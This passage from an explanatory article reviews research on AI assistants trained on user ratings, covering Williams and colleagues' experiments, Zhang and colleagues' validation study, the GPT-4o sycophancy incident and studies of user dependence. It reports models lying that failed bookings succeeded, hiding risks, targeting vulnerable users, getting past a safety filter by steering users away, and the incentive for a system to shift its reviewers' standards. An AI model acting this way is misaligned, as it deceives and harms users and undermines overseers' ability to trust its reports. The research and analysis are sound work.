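- *Booking.* The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it.
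- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to go ahead.
- *Politics.* Users revealed their views in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned it too.

The advice setting comes closest to rewarding the model for changing the user. A user who took the harmful action had a good experience, which raised her ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. They call what their models learned "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, because the models mostly exploited flaws in how people rate replies and didn't change users' preferences in a lasting way. They also tried training over as many as ten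 steps, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow manipulation.

Most people seeking help with an addiction also probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging it. So Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users' profiles suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful replies. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful replies, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

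The profiles made vulnerable users easy to identify, but the model could also learn from an arbitrary clue. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, it learned to target people whose favourite colour was red. When neither the profiles nor the opening messages contained a clue, the model had to infer who was vulnerable during the conversation, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

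### Safety data and filters

Adding standard safety examples did little to stop this in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the model being trained could still learn to be harmful from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the filter stopped it from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example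 by raising doubts about the trip. The filter's input included the failed tool calls, and its instructions specifically described hiding an error as deception.

### When the model can't tell who wants flattery

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* that hiding users' traits from a model, which a company might do to prevent targeting, can spread the flattery to everyone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort simulated users, with the user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from none to half, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

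Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this figure, but each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model became more likely to side with posters in both groups, though it could still distinguish the groups at least as well as before.

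Asking for honesty didn't help much. When a quarter or half of the training users wanted validation, the model sided with at-fault posters an average of 13 percentage points more often than before training, and 11 points more often when posters asked to be told if they were wrong. When the model could see each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users.

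Zhang and colleagues also replaced the user's reaction with a rating from another language model, which read the whole conversation but wasn't told what the user wanted. Raising the share of validation-seeking users from none to half still increased agreement with at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The increase was 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The conversation included replies that showed how pleased the user sounded, and the ratings closely followed her reactions. An independent rater may therefore still reward the flattery a user wants if it reads her replies.

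The main results come from one model and one kind of simulated user. But other developers had also trained models for empathy, and five of the six usable ones sided more often than their original versions with posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those models differed from the originals in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

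The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, but OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how much they contributed. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

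Before launch, users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update, and most of OpenAI's other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the choice of which version to release. Choosing between recommenders in this way can also favour those that change their users.

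OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but someone who becomes dependent on an assistant and is happy about it may also have high long-term satisfaction.

### Flattery without a change in the user

The GPT-4o incident is an example of a model flattering users rather than changing their preferences to get better ratings. Suppose a writer gives a thumbs-up to 60% of frank criticisms of her stories and 70% of compliments. An assistant trained on her ratings of single replies learns to compliment her, even if her preferences stay the same.

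Suppose she approves of 50% of compliments at first, but of 90% after receiving one. Training on single replies favours criticism. Over two replies, however, complimenting her twice earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 thumbs-up on average, while criticising her twice earns 1.2. An assistant would learn to flatter her for this reason only if its training connected the second rating to the first reply.

Flattery can still change people as a side effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophantic replies led users to trust the models more. If users who trust a model more also rate it higher, ordinary retraining on those ratings could reward models for increasing that trust, even if no model planned to do so.

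### Do assistants change the people who use them?

Experiments lasting several weeks have found changes mostly in people's attitudes to using AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

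People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic assistant than among those with the neutral one. Those with the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with other people.

The sycophantic assistant also made people feel more understood as the weeks went by. It kept no memory between conversations, so it couldn't have done this by learning about them, as the video platform's recommender may have done after the bedtime reminders. This is some of the best evidence that users might reward an assistant more after it has changed them. But the increase was small, and people didn't find the conversations more helpful over time. A thumbs-up might depend more on helpfulness than on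 feeling understood.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day experiment run with OpenAI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose AI, and whether they would choose a person, to talk to about personal issues:

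| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a person, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The study had no group without AI, but the non-personal group is a useful comparison. Its preferences hardly changed, so using ChatGPT for a month can't alone explain the shift in the other groups. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis. The study also measured whom people said they would turn to, not whom they actually turned to.

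Part of the shift may be a change in what people believe about AI. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues assigned people to a five-minute conversation with either an AI or a stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. People also rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected. They may have wanted the same kind of support all along and learned that an AI could provide it, much as Google's users learned which ads were worth looking at.

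Repeated use of an assistant may affect how people see it more than its memory does. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask an assistant for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The assistant had access to earlier conversations for some people, to their survey answers for others, and to no personal information for the rest. How close people felt to the assistant, and how competent and useful they found it, depended mainly on repeated exposure, but personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information.

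There is less evidence on whether repeated use changes users' opinions and values. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgement persisted for about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up. These results show that conversation can change opinions, but they don't show that training on ratings leads assistants to change them.

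Longer experiments are rare. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of methods, says controlled studies typically last weeks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that agreeable replies could keep people coming back and sharing more, which an assistant could then exploit. But the paper says the studies it cites don't establish this complete loop.

### What developers test before release

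When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It had research projects on emotional reliance, but these weren't part of the release process either. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

Such tests examine what a model writes rather than how it affects its users, and they can miss harmful changes even in the writing. Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the changes in Williams and colleagues' models or Zhang and colleagues' models, even though these models had become much more willing to encourage or excuse harmful behaviour in the settings the researchers checked.

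OpenAI and Google DeepMind have helped run experiments that follow users over time, so developers can measure such changes. Neither company's study describes such an experiment as a check that a model must pass before release. A developer could follow an ordinary A/B test with a period in which both groups rate identical replies, similar to the post-period Google added to its ads experiments.

### People who supervise the system they rate

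Suppose an engineer reviews code that an AI system writes, and her approvals help train it. If changing her standards would lead her to approve more code later, and training counts those later approvals, the system has an incentive to change her standards, just as a recommender has an incentive to change its users' preferences. Simulated recommenders have learned to act on that incentive, but nothing shows that deployed ones have. The recommender evidence therefore supports only the claim that AI systems could learn to change their supervisors' standards.

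Supervisors' standards could also slip as a side effect. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, she can't find the way alone. An engineer who has approved 200 good changes might likewise read the next one less carefully. That would be reasonable if the quality stayed the same, but it would also make her more likely to approve bad code.

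Supervision usually involves far fewer people than a feed, which makes small gains harder to learn. If some habit of the system raised approvals from 50% to 51%, an experimenter would need roughly 39,000 decisions with the habit and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. A large platform collects that much feedback quickly, but ten reviewers who each made 50 decisions each working day would need more than seven months. Noise limits training in a similar way, even though training doesn't have to pass a statistical test.

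Using a small team of reviewers offers less protection if the system has already learned manipulative behaviour from millions of users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, harmful behaviour sometimes carried over to new settings, and a model trained only to give advice also lied about bookings. A small team also has fewer people to notice if one reviewer's standards change, and a supervisor who works with the same system every day loses the anonymity that protects paid raters.

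Employers can train supervisors to watch for flattery, give them written standards and rotate them between systems. The GPT-4o case suggests that expertise can help, but only if the company acts on reviewers' warnings. Some expert testers noticed a problem that had not shown up in user ratings, and OpenAI launched the update anyway.

Supervisors can also check many claims against independent records, such as test results or an airline's list of bookings. No such record exists of what a feed's user really wants to read. But these records are best at exposing false statements. The filter in the booking experiment had the record of every failed attempt and still let through replies that steered users away from booking. A system's own explanation of its behaviour isn't an independent record. When Williams and colleagues had a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning, it nearly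 always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Independent records also help only while someone can interpret them. Oberman notes that people's unaided abilities may fade with disuse, even if the system has no incentive to weaken them. Neither a cap on the adviser's influence nor regular memory resets would prevent that.
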